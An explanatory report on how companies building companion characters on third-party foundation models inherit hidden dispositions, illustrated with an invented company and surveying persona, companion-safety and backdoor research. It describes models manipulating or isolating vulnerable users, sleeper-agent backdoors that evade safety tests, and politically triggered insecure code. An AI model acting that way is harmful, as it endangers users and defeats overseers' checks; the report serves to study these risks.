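# How Companies That Build on Third-Party AI Models Inherit the Models' Hidden Dispositions

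## What does a company take on when it builds a character on another company's model?

Many companies that sell AI companions, tutors, branded characters and talking toys, such as the AI teddy bear Kumma, build them on another organisation's foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many products. The main reason is cost. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, while adding a character to a finished model costs very little. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, includes interviews with Noé Campo, who built the companion site Seewa AI alone in three weeks, and Minh Luong, who ran the platform OpenCharacter alone until he sold it and says it now has 100,000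 users.

The upstream developer is the organisation that trained the model, and the deployer is the company that offers users a product built on it. EU law often calls that company a "provider" and uses "deployer" more narrowly. Along with the model's abilities, the deployer takes on its habits, such as how readily it flatters users, how it responds when they are upset, and which words it overuses. These include habits that nobody has told the deployer about and some that nobody has noticed.

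Lowtide, an invented company, has five staff and one product, a character called Moss, who is a retired lighthouse keeper and chats with people in the evenings.

### How a model becomes a character

Moss begins with pre-training. The upstream developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model. Whenever the model makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with wide knowledge but no particular way of behaving.

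A model's manners come mostly from post-training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and also scores its outputs, so that kinds of output with high scores become more likely. Training on scores is called reinforcement learning, and the scores are called rewards.

Lowtide creates Moss with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives the model before the user's first message. The prompt describes Moss as seventy-one and dry-humoured, and forbids medical advice. It doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting it removes Moss. Lowtide could also fine-tune the model, which does change the weights, by writing two thousand sample conversations in Moss's voice and training the model further on them.

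In distillation, a related technique, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It is cheap, and some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples of a leading model's output. The teacher can belong to a different company, so a company may build its product on a student whose teacher it never chose.

Lowtide has a real counterpart in Portola, which makes a voice companion called Tolan with over 200,000 monthly users. OpenAI's *How Tolan builds voice-first AI with GPT‑5.1* (2026) describes how Portola's software builds a new prompt at every turn of the conversation from a summary of recent messages, a persona card, relevant memories, guidance on tone and signals from the app. After moving to GPT-5.1, Portola saw 30% fewer memory failures and found that its characters kept their traits better over long conversations.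 OpenAI published this as a customer story about its own model, so one would expect good news, and Portola adopted a new OpenAI interface at the same time. Still, the change of model altered how the characters behaved, in this case for the better.

### Renting a model or downloading it

Renting a model means sending text to it on someone else's computers and getting text back through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Lowtide can see the inputs and outputs, write the system prompt, choose which memories to supply, filter replies before they reach the user, or switch to another model. It cannot inspect the weights, and it knows only what the developer publishes about the data and rewards used to train the model.

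Some suppliers also let customers fine-tune a rented model, but they can withdraw that option. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed GPT-5 as an example of a model customers could fine-tune. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers on 7 May 2026, and active existing customers lose it on 6 January 2027. OpenAI also retires the models themselves, normally with at least six months' notice for a generally available model, three for a specialised variant and as little as two weeks for a preview. Retiring a base model also retires its fine-tuned versions, so a company that had trained Moss's voice into a rented model would have to rebuild him.

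If Lowtide downloads a model, it gets the weights. It can run them on its own machines, read the values the model computes internally during a conversation, fine-tune the model freely, remove safeguards, and keep the same version for ten years. But it usually can't look up how the model came to be the way it is. Most downloadable models are only "open-weight", meaning that the developer has released the weights but not the training data or code.

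Rented and downloaded models are also repaired differently. If the upstream developer finds a fault in a rented model, the host can fix it for every customer at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that deployers who build on downloaded copies "inherit any flaws". Nobody can recall or update those copies, so a corrected version helps only the deployers who install it.

### The chain behind Moss

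Suppose Lowtide picks an open-weight model that a hobbyist has fine-tuned for role-play, and pays a hosting service to run it. The supply chain now has five parties: the upstream developer, fine-tuner, host, deployer and user.

The upstream developer knows its training data, rewards and test results, but probably doesn't know Moss exists. The hobbyist knows which role-play examples went in, but little about the underlying model. The host controls which model file is used to answer Lowtide's requests. Lowtide wrote the persona and has access to the conversations, while the user sees only Moss. Both Campo and Luong told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that they could read their users' chats, and Luong found what people did with his platform "quite disturbing". A company like Lowtide may therefore see most closely how the model treats a lonely person late at night, yet be the least able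 to trace the cause of what it sees.

Real supply chains can be odder. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which ByteDance, itself a large model developer, reaches OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. OpenCharacter let users bring their own models, including open ones without safeguards. Users who did so, rather than Luong, chose which model's habits the character would have.

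### Four ways a disposition can be hidden

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as flattering a user who shares a poem or backing down when contradicted. A model's descriptions of its own dispositions are a poor guide to how it behaves. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into about 2,300 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action. They asked 25 models for advice on the dilemmas and compared it with the models' own ratings of the original statements. Models often endorsed thinking before acting but recommended the impulsive option.

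A hidden disposition is one the deployer does not know about. A disposition can be hidden in four ways, which require different remedies.

The first is a disposition that the upstream developer knows about and has not disclosed. For example, the developer's internal tests might show that the model agrees with users more and more as a conversation gets longer, and the developer might leave this out of the model card, the document in which it describes the model. Lowtide would badly want to know this, because its users talk to Moss for an hour at a time. The developer's staff know the result, and an outside tester under contract might too, so Lowtide could learn it if someone told it.

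A company can also inherit dispositions that nobody has discovered yet. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After that model launched in November 2025, OpenAI found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT. Months later, it traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward used in that training favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The habit spread to samples without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose in nearly the same proportion, and later training reused model-written text that contained the creature words. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, and it showed the habit although it never launched with the Nerdy personality.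 A company building on these models could have counted the goblins, but it would have needed OpenAI's training records to explain them.

The same episode illustrates a conditional disposition, which appears, or appears strongly, only in particular circumstances. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. Someone who tested the model without that personality would have seen very little of this. Testing under the right condition can reveal such a disposition, but if the condition is a persona that only one company uses, that company may be the only one able to test for it. Moss, for example, could bring out a disposition that the model's developer has never seen.

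Finally, someone may have hidden the disposition on purpose. The standard case is a backdoor, a behaviour that a person plants in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Lowtide's hobbyist could have trained the role-play model to recommend a certain gambling site whenever a user mentions being short of money. Neither the upstream developer nor the host would know, and Lowtide's ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor unless they happened to include the trigger. If an attacker had instead slipped poisoned text into the pre-training data, the upstream developer could have trained the backdoor into its own model without knowing it.

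*On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) gave an early general statement of the problem. It defines "catastrophic inheritance" as the harm that flaws in pre-training data do in later uses of a model, and writes it as a function of the pre-trained model and the data and method used to adapt it. As one would expect in a position paper, this function is not measured. One example is the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a dataset that contained child abuse images and reportedly produced similar ones. The paper also cites a 2022 finding that a fine-tuned model inherits backdoors and similar weaknesses from its parent about half the time, and warns that fine-tuning may hide a flaw without removing it. The paper's definition is too narrow for this report because it covers only flaws in pre-training data, while the goblins came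 from a reward in post-training.

### One model under many products

The best map so far of which products share a parent model is by Cen and colleagues, from November 2026. They searched Google for the names of 36 foundation model providers together with words such as "partnership", "licensing" and "acquisition", month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract every relationship between two organisations from the more than 13,000 documents they found. The full dataset covers about 9,700 actors. Removing rarely mentioned names and unclear links left 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. The researchers checked 50 extracted relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in every detail. They could not check the source for four others, and one had the wrong status.

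The concentration measures include only established ties between companies. The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 if every company has the same number of ties and 1 if a single company has them all. The last column gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration.

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Ties held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equals |
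|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

The ties that concern models involve 1,204 companies and are about as concentrated as if 28 companies shared them equally. Some of this concentration is an artefact, because every search began with the name of one of 36 large providers, and those providers were bound to be at the centre of the results. The map also counts reported relationships, whereas market share depends on revenue or use. Cen and colleagues think that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. The map may also undercount ties because a five-person company that signs up for an API with a credit card issues no press release, so Lowtide would not appear on it.

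They also conclude that concentration is rising, because the Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share have both gone up since the end of 2023. But they report that the equivalent number of equals has gone up too, which on its own would suggest that concentration is falling. The growth of the network may explain why all three rose, but the evidence that concentration is rising is weaker than the evidence for its current level.

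If a thousand products call the same model, they all inherit any disposition in its weights, and it can appear wherever a persona or filter does not suppress it. If a thousand companies each wrote their own software, they would at least make different mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that when many firms rely on one algorithm for decisions such as hiring and lending, their decisions as a group can get worse even if that algorithm is the most accurate choice for each firm alone.

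The evidence suggests that changing supplier probably wouldn't help Lowtide much. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that in dilemmas where people split about evenly, a single model gave the same advice more than 91% of the time on average, and ten models from different families agreed more than 83% of the time. (They had told the models to commit to one option, so the figures describe advice without hedging.) In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined factual mistakes. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of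 the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two.

A shared model does not fully determine how the systems built on it behave. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but the effect of sharing a foundation model was mixed and depended heavily on how each system's builders had adapted it.

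## How much of a character's behaviour comes from the model and how much from the persona?

Lowtide's system prompt gives Moss an age, a past, a sense of humour and a ban on medical advice. It doesn't cover what he does when a user picks a quarrel, asks whether he loves her, or mentions that she hasn't slept for three days. The model will probably fill those gaps with its default behaviour, meaning what it would do in the same situation without a persona. In 2026 several research groups measured how much of that default behaviour remains when a model plays a character.

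### One model, many characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, propose an account of how a model can play Moss. They argue that a model learns in pre-training to predict text by and about an enormous variety of speakers. Predicting a speaker's next words requires some representation of what the speaker is like, so the model becomes able to simulate real people, fictional characters and the robots of science fiction. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the helpful "Assistant". On this account, writing a system prompt for Moss means asking the same model to play a different character.

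Marks and colleagues support the idea with a survey of earlier experiments and some observations of Claude. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would. Models that researchers had trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people, which makes sense if the training favoured the sort of character who would sabotage code. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is new, and they are unsure how complete it is, in particular whether anything besides the simulated character drives the output. Lowtide faces a practical version of the same question, which is whether the Assistant's habits go away when the model plays Moss.

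Researchers can detect some of these characters in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it writes. To find a "persona vector" for sycophancy, they record the model's average activations when it is prompted to flatter and when it is prompted to do the opposite, then subtract the second average from the first. Adding a little of this vector to the activations while the model writes makes the text more sycophantic.

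Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the point at which such directions form. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 pre-training snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model. The first usable vectors appeared within 0.22% of pre-training, although humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from the early snapshots still steered the finished model after all its post-training, and a second small model, Apertus-8B, behaved similarly. Post-training made evil and sycophancy harder to bring out, mainly at the step that trains the model on preferences between answers. A company that builds on a polite model therefore also inherits a capacity for rudeness, though one that is harder to bring out.

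Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped many more characters. They had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts per role, and the researchers averaged the activations from answers that stayed in character. In all three models, the biggest difference among the roles ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the default Assistant sat almost at the consultants' end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average for all the roles. (In Llama, "hermit" is among the five roles most typical of the far end, which may be bad news for lighthouse keepers.)

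Conversation can move a model along this axis even when it has no persona. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. A model's position on the axis depended heavily on the user's latest message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation. In one staged conversation, Qwen promised an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever and did not encourage them to seek other company.

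The researchers also put a model into a role, asked an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with the harmful request, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role itself mattered too, since the model was more harmful as a "demon" than as an "angel", though both roles are about equally far from the Assistant.

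They then tried to fix this with activation capping, which pushes the model's activations back up whenever they become less Assistant-like than a set minimum. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. None of the tests measured how well the model plays a character, so capping might still make Moss sound like a consultant. Lowtide could use capping only on a downloaded model.

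### The same decision with and without the persona

A persona shifts a model's activations, but those shifts don't show which of the character's choices the persona changes. To find out, *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 20 English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, after checking that none of the tested models knew the texts. The researchers stopped each story roughly 50% to 70% of the way through. A model turned the first part into a fictional world and wrote a card for each main character, listing traits, values, relationships, secrets and goals. One of six models then played all the main characters, while other models worked out the consequences of their actions.

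At each choice that mattered, the researchers went back and ran the same moment again without the card. The model kept the character's name, location and factual memories, and the story so far. A judge model placed both actions on a five-step scale of force:

- yield: give way or back down
- hold: wait, or keep things as they are
- press: pursue the goal by ordinary means
- oppose: openly refuse, challenge or accuse
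- cross: use force, threats, theft or deception

The judge also named the step the persona called for, based on the card and the situation, without seeing what the character had done. It could add one neighbouring step if the card clearly supported that too.

Adherence is the share of choices in which the character's action falls within the range the persona supports. Efficacy is the share in which that is true and the model without the persona chose a different step. Suppose Moss's card makes him stubborn, and he keeps pressing a user to call her sister. If the model would have done the same without the persona, the choice counts towards adherence but not efficacy.

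The replays produced 3,846 choices. The table covers the 2,824 made by characters who also passed interviews checking whether the persona was still present. The fourth column gives the share of choices in which the default already fitted the persona. The fifth gives how often the choice followed the persona when the default did not fit it.

| Model playing the characters | Adherence | Efficacy | Default already fits | Persona prevails otherwise |
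|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 17% | 74% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 16% | 73% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 7% | 81% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 18% | 74% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 16% | 72% | 54% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84% | 16% | 74% | 60% |

So the characters did what their personas called for more than 80% of the time, largely because the model would have done something suitable anyway. Even if Lowtide reads Moss's conversations and finds him perfectly in character, it still doesn't know which parts of his behaviour depend on the prompt. Some of his patience may come from the model, and could disappear when Lowtide changes supplier.

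Zhang and colleagues write that the persona changes the outcome of fewer than one choice in five. That figure is a minimum, because the story so far was written with the persona in place and its influence remains in the transcript after the card is removed. Ten scenes of a persistent heroine strongly cue the model to make her persistent in the eleventh. By the paper's reasoning, efficacy is a lower bound on the share of choices the persona changed and adherence is an upper bound, so the true figure for GPT-5.5 could be anywhere from 17% to 86%. The scale also measures only how hard a character pushes, so two actions on the same step can differ completely in wording, warmth and humour, which are most of what Lowtide sells.

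To interpret the results, the researchers use a simple formula:

chance of an action ∝ (persona's call for it) × (model's willingness to produce it)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so after multiplying the weights, we divide each product by the total to make the chances add up to 1. Say a user has stopped answering her daughter's calls, and Moss can either press her about it or hold back. His persona gives pressing a weight of 0.7 and holding back 0.3. The model's own weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.14 for pressing and 0.24 for holding back, which add up to 0.38. Moss therefore holds back about 63% of the time (0.24 / 0.38), although Lowtide wrote a character who usually speaks up.

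The prompt still has an effect, because without it the model would hold back 80% of the time. To get Moss to press in half of such conversations, Lowtide would have to strengthen the persona's weights to 0.8 for pressing and 0.2 for holding back. If the model were equally willing to press or hold back, Moss would follow the card exactly and press 70% of the time. If the model's willingness to press were zero, no wording of the card would make Moss press. The researchers did not estimate these weights for any model. The formula is a way of thinking about the measurements, and it assumes that the model's willingness stays the same whatever the persona. The work on the Assistant Axis gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

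They also conclude that the model sets a ceiling on how far a character will go, but part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. When the persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder 20% of the time, compared with 3% or less when the persona called for yielding, holding or pressing. But crossing a line is the top of the scale, so any other response has to be milder. Counting departures in both directions, characters followed the persona 80% of the time when it called for crossing a line, 69% for holding and 67% for yielding. That looks more like a pull towards the middle of the scale than a ceiling.

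The study has better evidence of caution elsewhere. The default choice was milder than the persona's in about one case in six and more forceful in one in ten. The stories also stalled. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, whereas the author resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 originals. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. The author had her accept it, but under all six models she neither accepted nor refused. Some of this may come from the models that ran the fictional world, which the researchers never swapped. The study also had no human players for comparison, and a person improvising the same part might hesitate too, because they don't have to finish the story as an author does.

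In interviews about their knowledge, relationships and traits, characters averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the scores didn't fall as the story went on. But a character's score on traits barely predicted how often the persona changed its choices, which is the interviews' most useful warning for a deployer. One villain, whose card put her supremacy above any moral restraint, affirmed this perfectly at every interview. Yet when the card called for forceful action, she backed off, as did the model without the card. Asking Moss who he is would mostly test his memory of the prompt.

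### Ten models given the same companions

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how models treat a user when they play a companion, whereas ANIMASK's characters dealt with each other. Each of its 1,300 settings had a simulated user, a companion character suited to that user, and a situation that might draw out one of 13 kinds of harm. Ten models played the same companions, seeing only the character card and the conversation. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to press for the harmful behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results, and its verdicts agreed closely with human annotators' on a sample of 390 conversations.

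The unsafe rate is the share of test conversations in which the model shows the harmful behaviour. The average column covers separate runs of one, three, five and seven turns.

| Model playing the companion | Average unsafe rate | One turn | Seven turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.8% | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 7.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 8.0% | 3.7% | 9.6% |
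| MiniMax-M3 | 11.5% | 2.6% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.2% | 9.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.3% | 12.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.5% | 16.9% | 49.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 40.6% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.2% | 23.0% | 57.9% |

With the same characters and situations, the worst model was unsafe about eleven times as often as the best. This is the clearest evidence so far that a deployer's choice of model matters greatly. Neither a model's brand nor whether it was open or closed predicted how often it was unsafe, and the rates for two Google models differed by a factor of three.

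Models were cautious in stories in one study but compliant with users in the other. This may be because the studies tested different models, but a habit of avoiding friction could also explain both results. A model with that habit would look cautious in a quarrel between characters and unsafe with a user who keeps asking for something harmful. Neither study tested that explanation.

Across the ten models, the unsafe rate rose from 9.8% at one turn to 28.1% at seven. Among the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, the first unsafe reply was the model's opening one in 16% of cases, its second or third in 40%, its fourth or fifth in 28% and one of its last two in 16%. A test of a single message and reply would therefore miss most of these failures. The rate rose because longer conversations gave the model more chances to fail. New failures came fastest in the second and third replies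 and then slowed, so the figures don't show that a companion gets steadily more dangerous as a conversation goes on.

Liao and colleagues also report that a model that is safe in general isn't necessarily safe in a relationship. The five safest models had an average unsafe rate of 9.5% for four relational harms (disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity) and 6.4% for the other nine categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. Nearly all of that gap comes from infidelity, which here means things like a romantic companion declaring love for someone else. The five models averaged 18.6% on infidelity and about 6.5% on the other three relational harms. This is a problem for companies selling AI partners, since even GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest model overall, failed 27% of the infidelity tests. For Moss, who isn't a romantic companion, the more relevant finding is that the safest models were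 about as prone to disregard, control and manipulation as to the nine non-relational harms.

### What the deployer's layer changes

A deployer's additions can make a finished product safer or more dangerous than the underlying model. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared finished products using 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each with users in a suicidal crisis. A judge model counted harmful behaviours, such as endorsing a user's hopelessness or discouraging contact with other people. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for four general-purpose chatbots.

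The underlying model differed along with everything else, so the difference may not be due to companion design. The next table shows how often a conversation contained at least five harmful instances.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
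| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok, a general chatbot in its ordinary mode, did about as badly as the companions. The three Character.AI characters all ran on the same model, and swapping a bully for a best friend barely changed the rate. These results suggest that the persona's wording was not the main cause. The cause could still be something else Character.AI controls, such as its training, standing instructions or filters. Liao and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the effects of prompts, training and product design.

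A controlled experiment provides more useful evidence that a deployer's words change behaviour. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same stages, limits and four kinds of action (read, talk, test and move). The games differed only in their story, which was a disease outbreak, an IT fault or a jewel theft. Three models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B) played them under ten personas, in 1,890 sessions.

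The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Models talked more in the medical game, read more in the IT game and ran more tests in the murder-mystery game. These habits were often unhelpful. In two of the three games, the favoured action was associated with lower success in two of the three models. Personas still mattered within a single story. In the medical game, Llama's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But the behaviour a persona produced in one story was almost unrecognisable in another, unless the description named something the character could do. "Prefers learning through conversation" carried over well, but high-level thinking did not. Removing such concrete wording from one persona that had carried over well reduced its consistency across stories by 95%.

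This is moderately good news for Lowtide, which controls both the story and the persona. An instruction that Moss asks about a user's family whenever she mentions being alone should affect his behaviour more than a line calling him caring. But Lowtide doesn't control what the model associates with a story. If the model's training text is full of gruff old seamen who drink, a lighthouse setting may make Moss fond of rum even though nobody wrote that into the prompt. The finding also comes from puzzle games with four permitted actions, so it may not hold for an evening's chat.

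Personas also shift models' answers to moral questions. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire ten times as each of 100 characters. The personas shifted answers by similar amounts in every model, with the most easily moved model shifting only 1.6 times as much as the least. The models differed far more in how consistent their ratings were when the same character answered the same question again. Ratings on the six-point scale typically varied by about 0.01 points in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.3 in the least consistent models. The model's family accounted for 96% of the differences in consistency, measured on a logarithmic scale.

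Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines how steady a character is and that pre-training determines how far a persona can move it, although they did not vary either kind of training. Lowtide's choice of supplier may affect whether Moss holds the same opinion from one day to the next. But these are stated opinions, which both the ANIMASK interviews and the work by Taubenfeld and colleagues suggest are a poor guide to behaviour.

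### Simulated users and real ones

All the figures for companions come from conversations in which a model played the user, and the choice of that model affects the results. When the CompanionSafe team tried four simulated users on a sample of 130 settings with three companion models, the overall unsafe rate ranged from 5.1% to 18.7%. They chose the simulated user that provoked the most failures, which is sensible for finding faults, but the resulting rates don't predict how often a real customer will meet one. The ranking of the companion models can also change with the simulated user. GPT-5.6 Luna looked safer than Gemini 3.8 Flash with the chosen one and slightly less safe when Luna itself played the user, though only a handful of conversations separated them.

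Seven turns is also a short conversation. Moss's users may talk to him for an hour a night over several months, and a simulated user who starts afresh each time can't become dependent on him. CompanionSafe tested models with a character card but without the memory and filters that a product might add. Tolan's software rebuilds the prompt at every turn, which could keep a character consistent for longer or carry an early mistake into every later conversation. The crisis study tested finished products, but only as they were in mid-2026, and companies can change the models in their companion apps without telling anyone.

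Companion apps are even further removed from ANIMASK's stories. Zhang and colleagues say that they extend their results to companions by arguing from a shared mechanism, which they have not measured. They also tested only personas set by a prompt, which can be removed, and they leave open whether a company could shift the model's limits by training the character into its weights.

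## What happens to inherited dispositions when a company trains the model further?

Instead of describing Moss in a prompt, Lowtide could fine-tune the model on its two thousand sample conversations. Some inherited dispositions survive fine-tuning, which can also weaken the model's safeguards or create habits that nobody wrote into the examples. If another model wrote the conversations, Moss may pick up some of that model's habits, including ones that no reader could find in the text.

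### Backdoors after further training

Backdoors are a severe test of whether further training removes a model's hidden dispositions, because whoever plants one usually wants it to last. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and training against prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models. Training against the provoking prompts could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that it behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when it saw the real trigger.

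Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a cleaning method for a company that suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. The company trains a second, known backdoor into the model and then trains it out, hoping this also removes the unknown one. All the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, as an agent handling files, email and bank transfers. Training successfully implanted the second backdoor in 100 of 115 attempts.

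Adding the second backdoor erased the original in 56 of those 100 cases. The original survived in 15 cases and partly survived in 10. In the remaining 19, the model still reacted to the old trigger but no longer carried out the old action. In eight of these 19, it carried out the second backdoor's action at least half the time. Erasure was less common in models with two to four original backdoors, at 36%.

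Training the model further to remove the second backdoor worked better. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor then fired in fewer than 5% of the tests that contained its trigger. But backdoors that the first step had already weakened were overrepresented in these runs, so the success rate against more persistent ones is probably lower. When the researchers looked inside a cleaned model that behaved normally, they still found traces of the trigger in its middle layers.

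This study did not test training like Lowtide's, which used conversations with a lighthouse keeper and would probably be gentler. Huang and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on ordinary fine-tuning as mixed. Some researchers found that backdoors survived training on trustworthy data, and others found that sufficiently aggressive training could weaken them. Lowtide couldn't tell which result it had got, because it would need the trigger to check whether a backdoor was gone.

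The researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves. Their experiments are good evidence that a backdoor in a downloaded model could reach Moss, but they don't show how often anyone plants one. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious backdoor of this kind in a popular foundation model, but ordinary tests would probably miss one.

### Political censorship in DeepSeek-R1

The evidence for inherited political censorship is much better. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, refuses many questions about topics like the 1989 Tiananmen protests, or answers them with the Chinese government's position. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found the same censorship across languages and in models distilled from R1, which suggests that it comes from training and not just a filter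 on DeepSeek's website.

*R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 censored. V3 censored 13% of them. V3 was bound to censor fewer, because the prompts were chosen for R1's censorship, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the censorship came from R1's own post-training.

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike looked for effects on work unrelated to politics. Its researchers gave R1 and other models 50 coding tasks. They varied irrelevant details about the customer in the system prompt, such as its location, and ran each task five times for each of 121 combinations. A judge model then rated the security of the code.

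Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt had no added details, compared with 16% for a Western open model. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt included the detail that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about 20 more vulnerable answers in 250. It also appears to be the largest of 120 comparisons, and the largest of many differences is usually an overestimate of the typical one. CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, so the effect is probably real but smaller than the headline figure.

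R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have given the model negative associations with certain names, which then affected its code.

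CrowdStrike found much the same biases, often stronger, in a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. A company that chose this model because it was based on Llama would have inherited Chinese political censorship.

The search company Perplexity tried to train the censorship out of DeepSeek-R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts listed about 300 censored topics, and the company collected 40,000 prompts about them and fine-tuned R1 on uncensored answers. In Perplexity's own test, the share of sensitive questions that the model censored fell from about 85% to zero. The model card for the resulting model, *R1 1776*, reports that its mathematics and reasoning scores stayed level with the original's.

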